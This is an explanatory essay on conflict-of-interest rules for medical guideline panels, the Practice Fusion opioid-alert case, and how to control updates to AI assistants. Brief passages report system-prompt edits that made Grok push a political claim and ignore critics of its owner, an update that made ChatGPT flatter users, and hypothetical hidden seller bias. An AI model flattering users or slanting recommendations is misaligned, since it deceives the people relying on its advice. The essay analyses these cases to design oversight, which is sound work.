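Three sets of rules have shaped how medical organisations handle panel members with conflicts of interest. The American College of Chest Physicians adopted the earliest for the ninth edition of its guideline on blood clots, following a proposal in *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010). The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) then set national standards for the US. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association with members in 48 countries, issued nine principles drawn up by Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues (2015), who accept that some panels can't avoid conflicts altogether.

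The chest physicians went furthest in changing who leads. They chose a methodologist (a specialist in research methods) with no conflicts to lead each chapter, and a clinical expert, who might have conflicts, to serve as deputy. They also treated intellectual conflicts, such as having run a trial on which a recommendation depends, as seriously as financial ones.

| Stage | Chest physicians, 2010 | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | Guidelines International Network, 2015 |
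|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panel | Leave out experts with many conflicts | Candidates declare their interests; members give up affected investments, marketing work and advisory boards; those with conflicts stay in the minority | Avoid members with conflicts as far as possible; an oversight committee applies the rules |
| Framing the question | A methodologist without conflicts leads | No chairs with conflicts; no role for funders | No conflicts for the chair, or at least for a co-chair who leads |
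| Arguing | Experts with conflicts help interpret the evidence but miss the final discussion | Members explain how their conflicts could affect the work | Experts with conflicts may contribute if the panel hears a balance of opinion |
| Voting | No vote on recommendations where a member has a conflict | No separate rule | No vote for anyone with a direct financial conflict |
| Writing | The methodologist has the main responsibility | No role for funders | Publish members' interests |

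### The purpose of each rule

The rules on chairs protect the process of choosing the other members. A chair who advises a drug's maker could fill the panel with colleagues who already like the drug, even if none of them has taken the company's money.

A voting rule can't correct a slanted question, because the question is set before the vote. A panel that compares a new blood-pressure pill with a placebo will probably recommend it, while a panel that compares it with a cheap generic may not. The maker gains from the comparison with a placebo even if every member judges the evidence honestly, so the Institute of Medicine keeps funders out of the whole process.

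Recusal means keeping a person with a conflict of interest out of a discussion, a vote or both. The two coordinators of a 2025 German guideline on throat cancer, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, had conflicts affecting two sections and abstained from voting on them. But members who only abstain from voting can still persuade the others during discussion. *Recommendations for the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis in Saudi Arabia* describes how its panel tried to limit this influence with a rule of "no strong advocacy", which let members give an opinion but not repeat it or press it forcefully. The chairs had to judge what counted as forceful, and a famous specialist may persuade the panel by giving an opinion just once.

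The final wording matters because most panels grade their advice. In GRADE, a widely used grading system, a strong recommendation suits all or almost all patients, while a weak one suits most and leaves more of the decision to the doctor and patient. Whoever drafts the text can switch a drug's recommendation between strong and weak without changing the description of the trials.

These rules also cover only work on the panel. The first author of the chest physicians' eighth edition had declared fees from several makers of blood-clot drugs, and the College restricted the expert's role in the ninth. According to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, the same expert was first author of a practical guide that appeared three months after the ninth edition, with some funding from Pfizer. The article argues that the guide exaggerated the drugs' benefit. The expert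 also remained the main consultant on blood clots to Accreditation Canada, which sets standards for hospitals.

### What four votes out of fifteen can do

Keeping members with conflicts in the minority protects a panel less than it seems to if recommendations need broad agreement. Suppose a panel of 15 requires 80 percent:

votes needed to pass = 0.80 × 15 = 12

votes needed to block = 15 − 12 + 1 = 4

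Four members consult for the maker of a branded blood-pressure drug, and the other 11 want to recommend a generic first. The recommendation fails despite an 11-to-4 vote in favor. The panel may then say instead that either drug is suitable, which is worth a good deal to the maker of the more expensive one. The four make up 27 percent of the panel, and the Institute of Medicine's standard would allow seven conflicted members.

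The 80 percent rule ensures that recommendations have wide support, but it also halves the number of members a company needs to block one, from eight under a simple majority to four. The four conflicted members have much less power to push a recommendation through. To get the branded drug recommended, they would need the votes of eight of the other 11 members. If they stayed out and the threshold became 80 percent of those voting, the drug's supporters would need nine of the 11.

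Recusal therefore solves the blocking problem only if the panel calculates the percentage from only the members allowed to vote. If four members are recused and the panel still requires 12 votes, the 11 remaining members can't pass anything, so the recusals have the same effect as four votes against. If seven of the 15 members are recused, however, only eight people decide, and any two of them can block a recommendation.

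### How the chest physicians' rules worked

Neumann evaluated the ninth edition in a doctoral thesis, *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2014), using interviews and a study of its votes. Guyatt, who had helped design the rules, supervised the thesis and worked on both studies. The researchers acknowledged their own intellectual conflict, since three of the five who did the interview study were strongly invested in GRADE.

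Panels settled most recommendations by discussion, with no clear point when members with conflicts should leave. Twelve of the 15 methodologists and experts interviewed thought panels applied the restrictions loosely. One methodologist described "hammering the recommendations more or less until everybody was happy", with everyone allowed to comment.

Nine of the 628 recommendations remained in dispute, and the 67 people at a final conference settled them by anonymous electronic vote. The organisers repeatedly told them not to vote where they had a conflict of interest. Neumann and colleagues later asked all 67 how they had voted and searched their publications for declared ties. On seven of the disputed recommendations, only 5 to 33 percent of those with conflicts had abstained for that reason. Some may not have understood the rule, and some of the ties may have been more than three years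 old and so no longer relevant.

In an eighth dispute, over specialised clinics for patients on blood thinners, all 14 people with conflicts abstained. This is partly because the publication search found no ties on this subject, so the 14 were only those who had declared a conflict themselves. During the debate, one attendee also called out to a speaker, "You are conflicted," and a public reminder like this may work better than an honour system with a secret ballot.

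The votes that broke the rule could have changed at most two results. One was a choice between heparin injections and a compression device with aspirin after orthopaedic surgery. Heparin won by nine votes, and 18 people with conflicts voted. Five had ties only to heparin makers, four only to an aspirin maker and nine to both. In the other vote, older drugs such as warfarin beat heparin by ten votes. Fifteen people with conflicts voted, nine with ties only to heparin makers. If those ties influenced the nine, they narrowed the winning margin. The ban failed to stop members with conflicts from voting, but it is much less clear that their votes distorted the guideline.

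The interviewees also disagreed about intellectual conflicts. All the methodologists considered them a possible source of bias, but only five of the ten leading experts did. Some experts complained that the methodologists had their own stake in GRADE and in the reviews they had written. Neumann concluded that such conflicts may be too common to justify excluding people, and that a panel might do better to include opposing views. Everyone interviewed, including the experts who had lost influence, valued having a methodologist without conflicts.

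### Payment limits at the US cancer network

A limit in dollars is easier to enforce than a rule about discussions. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, publishes the most widely used guidelines in oncology, and insurers rely on such guidelines to decide what to cover. Since 2015, it has limited panel members to $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 in total from all companies. Consulting fees, speaking fees and ownership interests count towards these limits, but research funding, meals and travel do not. The network should ask members who exceed either limit to resign and should not appoint candidates who do.

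In *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest policy* (2024), Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues checked the physicians on the network's panels for the 20 most common cancers against the public payments database. Breaches of the policy were uncommon, peaking at 29 of 531 panel seats in 2017 and falling to 3 of 554 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced company payments to doctors generally.

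In 2014 and 2015, breaking the limit had little visible consequence, and the member stayed for at least another full year in 34 of 42 cases. Researchers drew attention to the breaches in 2016, and the network promised to keep monitoring payments. From 2017 to 2020, members who broke a limit stayed on in only 34 of 73 cases (47 percent), compared with 89 percent of cases for members within the limits. Members who exceeded a limit by a fifth or more were also more likely to leave than those who were just over it.

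Saririan and colleagues could see which members left but not whether anyone had asked them to leave. Some may have resigned for other reasons, though that would not explain why departures rose so sharply after 2016. The network says about half of the apparent breaches it has reviewed came from incorrect or misleading database entries. If the members who stayed were the ones with incorrect entries, enforcement was nearly complete, but the study can't show whether they were.

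The network seems to have been less strict about new members. The share of them who had exceeded a limit in the year before joining rose from 2.7 percent in the early period to 5.5 percent in the later one. One physician joined a panel after receiving $214,656 in 2015, more than four times the overall limit. The most a sitting member received was $561,856, in 2016.

Even perfect enforcement would leave a gap, because the limits are based only on how much a member receives, not on what the money is for. A specialist who earns $25,000 from a company with no product in the panel's field has to leave, while one who earns $19,000 from the maker of the drug under discussion can stay.

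Research funding doesn't count towards the limits, and Saririan and colleagues point out that the network's policy did not require recusal even for members with substantial research funding related to a drug under discussion. A physician could run a company's multimillion-dollar trial of a drug, receive no payments that count, and still help decide whether doctors should use it.

There is a case for treating research money differently, since it mostly pays for trials, and the people who ran a trial know its weaknesses. But a researcher's publications, staff and next grant may depend on the company and on the drug's success. The sums can also be far larger than speaking fees, as they were for those who wrote the US diabetes guideline. Saririan and colleagues suggest that the network could drop its blanket limits and require recusal in more situations. The researcher could then explain the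 trial, answer questions and leave before the panel decides. The chest physicians' experience suggests that someone would have to make sure the researcher left.

### How often organisations follow their own rules

The cancer network is unusual because outsiders can check its rule so precisely. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Thirty-six had a public policy on conflicts in guidelines, and only one of those policies met all seven Institute of Medicine standards the team checked. Seventeen named no method for managing a conflict once a member had declared it. Only two required members to explain how a conflict could affect their work.

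Many organisations also broke their own rules. Of the 16 that required members with conflicts to be in the minority, 12 violated this in at least one of the five guidelines examined. Of the 15 that barred chairs with conflicts, 10 published a guideline whose chair had one. Brems and colleagues counted every commercial tie that authors declared, whether or not the organisation considered it relevant, so they may have included some harmless ones. But an earlier survey by Campsall and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of 41 organisations that said most members must be free of conflicts, 25 had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed industry ties.

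Conflict-of-interest policies have still improved. In a survey from before the 2011 standards, 48 percent of organisations had a policy, and more than half of those policies met none of the standards. Brems and colleagues found that 78 percent of organisations had one, and only 6 percent of those policies met none of the standards.

The Institute of Medicine's standards are now 15 years old. Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) surveyed professional guideline developers for *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*. Most wanted an update, with conflict of interest among the main areas to revise, but they disagreed about who should do it. The most popular choice, a committee linked to the North American branch of the Guidelines International Network, got 36.4 percent. Wang, Liu and Chen (2025) agreed in a published reply that the standards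 need revising, but objected that the survey offered no concrete plan. The network's 2015 principles also remain in use. In October 2025, *The ARIA® guidelines and the EUFOREA non-evidence-based algorithm cannot be compared* cited them to criticise a rival group's allergy advice for not listing its authors' conflicts.

### Whether strict rules cost expertise

The main objection to strict rules is that companies seek out the leading experts, so a panel that excludes people with company ties also loses their knowledge. The Institute of Medicine acknowledged that experts may know things about how researchers designed and ran a trial that are hard to learn otherwise, and that some of these experts may have no substitute.

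The chest physicians' experience gives the objection some support. Three methodologists worried that the guideline was worse because experts had lost interest or the College had excluded them. In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the leading expert clashed openly, and those involved said they would not work on the next edition. But these are opinions about the process, and nobody identified a recommendation that was wrong because an expert was missing.

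The usual reply is that equally qualified people with fewer ties are available. Saririan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mitchell and colleagues that looked for alternatives to the cancer network's panel members. It found oncologists at the same institutions and career stage who had received much less from industry. So the network could probably fill many seats with less conflicted people. But oncologists matched this way may not know a particular drug equally well. A rare disease may also have only a handful of specialists, all of whom have worked on the same company's trials.

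Panels can also use experts without letting them decide. The Institute of Medicine recommends bringing in experts with conflicts as consultants and reviewers. *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* describes a similar approach at the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, where subject experts clarify clinical questions, join working-group discussions and review documents, but don't vote on recommendations. Panels that do this get most of the experts' knowledge, though the experts can still influence the people who vote.

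Panels could also treat some ties as more serious than others. In CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Choudhry argues that owning shares in the maker of a recommended drug is a strong conflict, while working at an institution with unrestricted research grants from industry is probably a weaker one. Panels could then exclude only people with the strongest ties and lose fewer experts.

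### Which rules have changed recommendations

There is good evidence that who sits on a panel affects what it recommends. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 22 studies in which people who performed a procedure generally approved of it for more uses than people who did not. In five further comparisons, multidisciplinary panels were generally more cautious than single-discipline panels. These studies concern professional background, not company payments, but they support mixing specialists with other doctors and methodologists.

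The closest evidence on recusal comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. A 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed which side won at any of them. Recusal could matter more on a guideline panel that needs 80 percent agreement, because a few votes can decide the result.

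The largest change followed the chest physicians' reform, when strong recommendations fell from 64 percent of the total in the eighth edition to 33 percent in the ninth. In *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength of recommendations*, Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017) attribute a large effect to conflict management and methodology together. Their effects are hard to separate because the ninth edition also applied GRADE more strictly. Recusal probably explains little of the drop, since experts with conflicts mostly stayed in the discussions. Giving methodologists the lead and grading more strictly are likelier causes. Weaker recommendations are not always better, because they may lead doctors to underuse treatments that work.

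The other rules rest mainly on judgment. None of these studies shows that selling shares, keeping members with conflicts in the minority, appointing a chair without conflicts or setting a dollar limit changes what a panel recommends. Saririan and colleagues measured who stayed on the panels, but not what the panels recommended. The Institute of Medicine's 2009 committee found no systematic studies of whether a guideline's funding affects its content. Barry, Chan and colleagues faced the same lack of evidence in *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* (2013). They still recommended that companies selling the treatment options should not fund leaflets and videos that help patients choose a treatment, because patients are less able than doctors to spot a bias.

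Barring funders is easier to justify without proof than barring specialists, because a panel may be able to find other money but may not be able to replace the specialists' knowledge. None of these studies tested a rule directly by giving two similar panels the same evidence and applying the rule to only one of them.

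## Controlling who can change an assistant's recommendations

A guideline panel works for months and then publishes one document under its members' names, but the staff who run an AI assistant can change its recommendations on any day, usually without a vote and often without anyone outside the company noticing. The panel rules can still help, but an operator first has to know which changes matter and who can make them.

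### What an update can change

| Part of the assistant | Who can usually change it | A change that would help a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, which may not be the operator | Training on ratings that favour familiar brands |
| System prompt | A few of the operator's engineers or product managers | A sentence telling the model to prefer partners |
| Source list | Staff who license content or block bad sites | A new publisher that earns commission on products it reviews |
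| Ranking rule | Search engineers | More weight for recent papers, which favours newly launched drugs |
| Product feed | The sellers, within the operator's rules | A new description or price |
| Safety or style rules | Policy and design staff | A rule to name a specific product in every answer |

Safety and style rules are easy to overlook because they seem unrelated to sellers. For example, a cautious-sounding rule that the assistant may name only drugs approved for the patient's condition would also exclude cheap older drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for unapproved uses.

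Commercial pressure can reach all these people in ordinary ways. A partnership contract may promise a shop or publisher prominent placement. A sales team with a quarterly target may ask why the assistant so rarely mentions products. A seller's representative may get to know the staff who maintain the source list.

Correction requests are the hardest to refuse because they are often right. Suppose the maker of a branded blood-pressure pill reports ten errors in a year, each of which makes the pill look worse than it is, and the operator fixes them all. Errors that make the pill look better than it is, or the generic look worse, remain because nobody has a reason to look for them. Each fix makes the assistant more accurate, but together they bias its recommendations towards the brand.

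### What the drug industry asks of OpenEvidence

Consultants already offer to help drug companies with this kind of work. Miller, Gregory and Vaudrey (2026), in *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, advise companies to monitor what OpenEvidence shows doctors about their drugs, correct factual errors and get new studies indexed sooner. They describe a doctor who asks about heart drugs and gets a competitor's three-year-old study because the assistant hasn't indexed a newer, better trial. They insist that none of this is manipulation, and the doctor would be better off with the newer trial. But a company will probably work harder to get a favourable trial indexed than a disappointing one.

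An adviser to OpenEvidence's chief executive gave a keynote at the 2026 meeting of a professional society for staff who publish drug-company research. In *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, Nobes, Sanders and colleagues (2026) describe the discussion that followed. They ask how licensing agreements affect which research the assistant summarises, and how its summaries can represent all the evidence if it lacks access to some journals. They also ask whether its ranking of evidence undervalues "real-world" studies, which use records of ordinary care instead of trials.

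An independent reviewer might ask the same questions. The one about real-world studies also matters commercially, because drug companies fund many of these studies and ranking them higher would put them into more answers. Nobes and colleagues do not report that anyone paid for a change or that OpenEvidence made one.

### The Practice Fusion case

The closest precedent for a paid change to medical recommendations predates chatbots. Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and earned money from drug companies. The software showed alerts that suggested a test, a question or a treatment plan for the patient whose record was open. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how the company sold one of these alerts to an opioid maker. The document calls the maker "Pharma Co. X", which prosecutors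 later identified as Purdue Pharma.

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. Early on, they considered helping doctors find out whether patients had a history of substance abuse before starting them on long-term opioids. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading product was falling because doctors had become hesitant.

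Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. The company knew that selling an alert on its expected return was illegal, and a manager told colleagues to leave that figure out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. The proposal also included a study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

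Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, most of it for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past records. Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

#### How marketers shaped the alert

Purdue's director of online marketing reviewed drafts of the alert with the Practice Fusion manager who earned a commission on the deal. In January 2016 the director asked for a box in which doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. The manager sent back a draft that listed these opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change in a medical review, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

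In mid-March the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any, and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but left out its recommendations. Instead, at Purdue's request, they took a list of treatments from a medical journal article and added opioids to it. They left out the article's warnings about overdose and advice on preventing misuse.

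The alert went live on July 6, 2016, and had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more. The third prompted the doctor for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options. One option was opioids, and others included physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and referral to a specialist.

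The menu named no brand and didn't need to, because Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids. A doctor reading the menu could not tell that a marketing department had asked for one of the lines.

At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million patient visits and that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's data also showed that pain had fallen in only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any treatment compared, though these patients may have been harder to treat. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme because it had not had a proper legal review. The documents Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the programme's commercial purpose.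 The alert stayed in use until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

The alerts' effect on prescribing is uncertain. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, but doctors who treat more patients for pain would also have received more alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) would require Practice Fusion to admit that the alerts caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, but only if the company broke the agreement.

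#### How prosecutors uncovered it

Federal prosecutors in Vermont were already investigating companies that sell health-record software. According to the newspaper Seven Days, the investigation began after a prosecutor noticed that a software error may have contributed to a woman's death. Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims* reports that prosecutors first demanded documents from Practice Fusion in March 2017 and made five more demands between April 2018 and January 2019. A grand jury subpoena followed in March 2019.

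Practice Fusion repeatedly told prosecutors that it had found nothing troubling. The prosecutors continued part of the investigation covertly, and the company cooperated fully only after they said they were ready to bring charges. The most damaging evidence was in the company's emails and spreadsheets, which users of the software could not have seen.

#### What the settlement required

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a $25.4 million criminal fine, the $959,700 from Purdue and a $118.6 million civil settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement covered the opioid alert, thirteen other sponsored alerts, and allegations that the company had obtained certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do.

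The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that drug makers chose the guidelines behind these alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion admitted wrongdoing only in the opioid case. In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion, according to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont.

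The settlement also set detailed rules for future sponsored alerts, which Practice Fusion's parent company, Allscripts (2020), published in a stock-market filing:

- Sponsors could have no part in an alert's design, wording or triggers, or in the choice of guideline. Their medical staff could still check it for safety and for consistency with the drug's label.
- Practice Fusion could not accept money from a sponsor's marketing budget, sell an alert on its expected return or take payments that depended on results.
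- Experts in the relevant field had to review each alert, and a compliance officer had to approve it in writing.
- The chief clinical officer had to explain in writing why it was safe to omit any part of a guideline.
- Compliance staff had to monitor random samples of employees' work on sponsored alerts, including their messages.

The law firm Crowell & Moring says Practice Fusion had to keep every version of its code used for testing or certification. The company also had to put its internal documents about the Purdue deal online. There were more than 400 of them, according to the *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.'s Resolution* (2020) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont.

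An outside overseer, chosen with the prosecutors' approval, had to review each new sponsored alert before launch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) barred anyone who had worked for Practice Fusion or had an interest in it from serving. The overseer's medical experts could have no financial connection to the sponsor, although Practice Fusion paid the overseer's bills.

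In *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the overseer adequate information, did not pay some of the overseer's expenses and failed to replace it when it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks of supervision.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

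The opioid alert took months of meetings, while an edit to a system prompt can take minutes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the version of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team watch for problems day and night. It did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin (2025).

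xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. In that case, the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The February edit protected the company's owner, and the May edit promoted a political message that somebody with access wanted users to read. Neither served a seller. But they show that one person could change the answers for every user despite a rule requiring review.

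People noticed the May edit within hours because Grok's replies were so odd, but an assistant told to prefer one of two equally good running shoes would give replies that seem normal.

There appears to be no public record of a seller paying for an update that changed the recommendations of a general assistant such as ChatGPT. This is only mildly reassuring, because Practice Fusion's alert ran for nearly three years and the proof was in private emails.

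### A procedure for approving updates

The panel rules and the Practice Fusion settlement suggest how an operator could control updates to its assistant. No operator seems to have published a test of such controls, so the case for them rests largely on analogy, which fails in several ways.

The most obvious difference is the number of changes. Practice Fusion's overseer had up to 60 days to review one alert, while the operator of a large assistant may make thousands of small changes a year. People can review only some of these, but they should review any change that names a product or seller, alters a ranking rule, adds a source that earns money from sellers, or began with a request from a seller or the sales team. An automatic test can check the rest.

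#### The people who approve

The people who approve updates should declare their interests in a register, as panel members do, including shares in sellers, recent employers and paid work. But while a panel can recruit outsiders, an operator's employees depend on the operator for their salaries and often own its shares, and declaring that interest doesn't remove it. The changes with the most money at stake therefore need an outside reviewer. Practice Fusion's dispute with its overseer suggests that the reviewer's fees should be paid in advance, through someone the operator does not control.

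Recusal has to work differently for updates because they are rarely put to a vote. One engineer proposes a change and another approves it, so the operator's software can enforce recusal by rejecting approvals from anyone with a registered interest in the products affected. The software should also require two approvals and make them impossible to bypass, since honour systems failed both at xAI and among the chest physicians. But reviewers often can't tell beforehand which products a change will affect. If a later test shows that one brand gained, the operator can check whether an approver had an interest in it.

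Nobody whose pay depends on sales should approve a proposed change, or edit it as Practice Fusion's account manager did. Sales staff can still propose changes in writing. Approvers also need to know the subject, which the chief medical officer in that case did not. Excluding sales staff from approval works less well for an assistant than for a panel, because automated tests that count revenue can still bias the assistant.

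#### The wording

Funders should have no role in writing the system prompt, the ranking rule or the style rules. They can report errors through a public form, with evidence, and the operator's own staff can write the correction. Companies with marketing departments are more likely to complain, so the staff should check whether the assistant makes the same mistake about competing products, especially those from companies without one.

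A person writes every sentence of a panel's guideline, but an assistant's model generates a new answer each time, often from pages and product feeds that sellers wrote. Keeping funders away from the operator's instructions doesn't stop that material from influencing answers, so the guards against planted content are also needed.

#### The brand test

The operator should compare the old and new versions' recommendations before releasing any update, even one that doesn't change the model. Panels have no such test, so an assistant is easier to protect in this respect.

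The test also catches unintended effects, which the rules about people cannot. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI didn't intend this, and a register of interests would not have stopped it. Similarly, a change meant to shorten answers could make an assistant stop mentioning a cheaper generic drug.

Besides counting brand names, the operator should count the types of treatment or product the assistant recommends and how often it advises buying nothing. Practice Fusion's menu contained no brand names, so it would have passed a test that counted only brands.

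#### The log and the way back

A public change log should record what part of the assistant changed, when and why, whether a seller asked for the change, and which brands gained or lost most in the test. Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised, covers only one of the parts an update can change. Publishing the full ranking rule would help spammers, so the operator could show it only to the outside reviewer and publish the measured effect. Few people will read thousands of log entries, so a monthly summary of the largest shifts would be more useful.

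Rollback means restoring the previous version if an update goes wrong. An operator can often restore an old system prompt in minutes, whereas the WHO withdrew its guidelines on children's pain only after seven years. Restoring everything at once may bring back a security hole or a wrong dose that the update fixed, so the operator should be able to undo each part separately. An operator that rents its model can't return to a version that the developer has retired.

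### A worked example

Suppose an operator puts 1,000 different questions about running shoes to the old and new versions of its assistant. One brand rises from 300 recommendations to 360:

shift = 0.36 − 0.30 = 6 percentage points

standard error = √[(0.36 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 1,000] ≈ 2.1 points

95 percent interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 2.1 ≈ 1.9 to 10.1 points

The interval excludes zero. If the operator had suspected this brand from the start, the result would be good evidence of a shift. But suppose it checked 50 brands and picked out the one that moved most. A shift this large in either direction would occur by chance in about 0.4 percent of comparisons. If the 50 comparisons were independent, the chance of seeing at least one would be:

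1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁵⁰ ≈ 19 percent

This figure is rough because one brand's gain is usually another's loss, but it is far too high to treat the shift as proved. A common correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of brands, which gives 0.1 percent. To meet that threshold, the brand would have needed about 370 recommendations.

The operator should therefore rerun the test for this brand alone, using fresh questions. The old questions may happen to suit the shoe, perhaps because too many involve runners with wide feet, and would then give the same misleading result. Because the operator has now named the brand in advance, the ordinary 5 percent threshold applies.

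The rerun should be larger than the original test because chance probably inflated the biggest of the 50 measured shifts. About 960 answers per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift of 6 points, but detecting a 4-point shift would take about 2,130. If the operator used only 1,000 again and the brand's count rose from 305 to 320, the interval would run from about −2.6 to 5.6 points, consistent with both no effect and a shift nearly as large as the first one.

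If the rerun confirms the shift and no legitimate cause, such as a price cut or a better shoe, explains it, the operator can undo parts of the update one at a time and repeat the test until the shift disappears. For drug recommendations, it makes sense to hold back the update until the rerun is complete.

Testing each update only against the previous one would miss a slow drift. A gain of half a point is far too small to detect with 1,000 answers per version, but twelve such gains add up to the 6 points in the example. The operator should also compare each new version with a fixed one from, say, a year earlier. If it can no longer run that version, it can compare the new answers with saved ones, as long as it asks the same questions and counts the recommendations the same way.

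## What disclosure laws require

Operators that test their updates for brand shifts and publish the results do so voluntarily. The law requires much less, and most of the relevant rules predate AI assistants. Disclosure means telling people about payments or interests that might have shaped the advice they rely on. The table shows who must disclose what, and to whom, under the main US and EU rules.

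| Rule | Who must reveal | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Physician Payments Sunshine Act | Makers of drugs and medical devices | Payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals | The public, through a database |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | Payment that would mislead people if hidden | Consumers |
| EU unfair-practices list, point 11a | Businesses that provide search results | Advertising and payment for a higher ranking | Consumers |
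| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Online platforms | Who paid for an ad; the main criteria behind recommendations | Users |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 39 | Very large platforms and search engines | Details of every ad | The public |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems | That the user is dealing with AI | Users |
| US health-software rule | Developers of certified record software | Who funded a predictive tool | Clinicians who use it |

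### Payments to doctors

Congress passed the Sunshine Act in 2010, a year after the Institute of Medicine called for a national disclosure programme (Federal Register, *Medicare, Medicaid, Children's Health Insurance Programs; Transparency Reports and Reporting*, 2013). The act requires companies whose drugs, devices or supplies Medicare or Medicaid can pay for to report every year what they gave to doctors, teaching hospitals, physician assistants and several kinds of specialised nurses (Social Security Administration, *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*).

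The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. For 2025, it published 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, an average of about $860 each. Each record lists the company, the recipient, the date, the amount, the purpose (such as consulting, food or research) and any product the payment relates to. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, for 2026 companies can leave out a payment below $13.82 unless the recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13.

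The information comes from the company that paid, so outsiders can use it to check what the recipient declares. Suppose a cardiologist reviews updates to an assistant's advice on blood pressure and declares no ties to industry. A hospital considering buying the assistant can compare that declaration with the payment records, as researchers have done with guideline authors. But a payment made in January 2026 may not appear until the end of June 2027, and some research payments stay confidential for up to four years. CMS doesn't judge whether a payment creates a conflict of interest, and it leaves companies and recipients to settle disputes about the data.

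The database doesn't cover money that an assistant's operator receives, because the statute's list of recipients includes no software companies. A drug maker that advertises on OpenEvidence therefore doesn't have to report what it spends there. That advertising also pays for doctors' free access, which benefits each of them, but the statute excludes benefits that reach clinicians through a third party if the manufacturer doesn't know who the clinicians are. The statute leaves states free to require reports from other kinds of company, so a state could make the operators of clinical assistants publish their income from drug makers.

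### Hidden payment under US consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. This standard doesn't depend on the technology, so it applies to an AI assistant's answer as much as to a newspaper advertisement.

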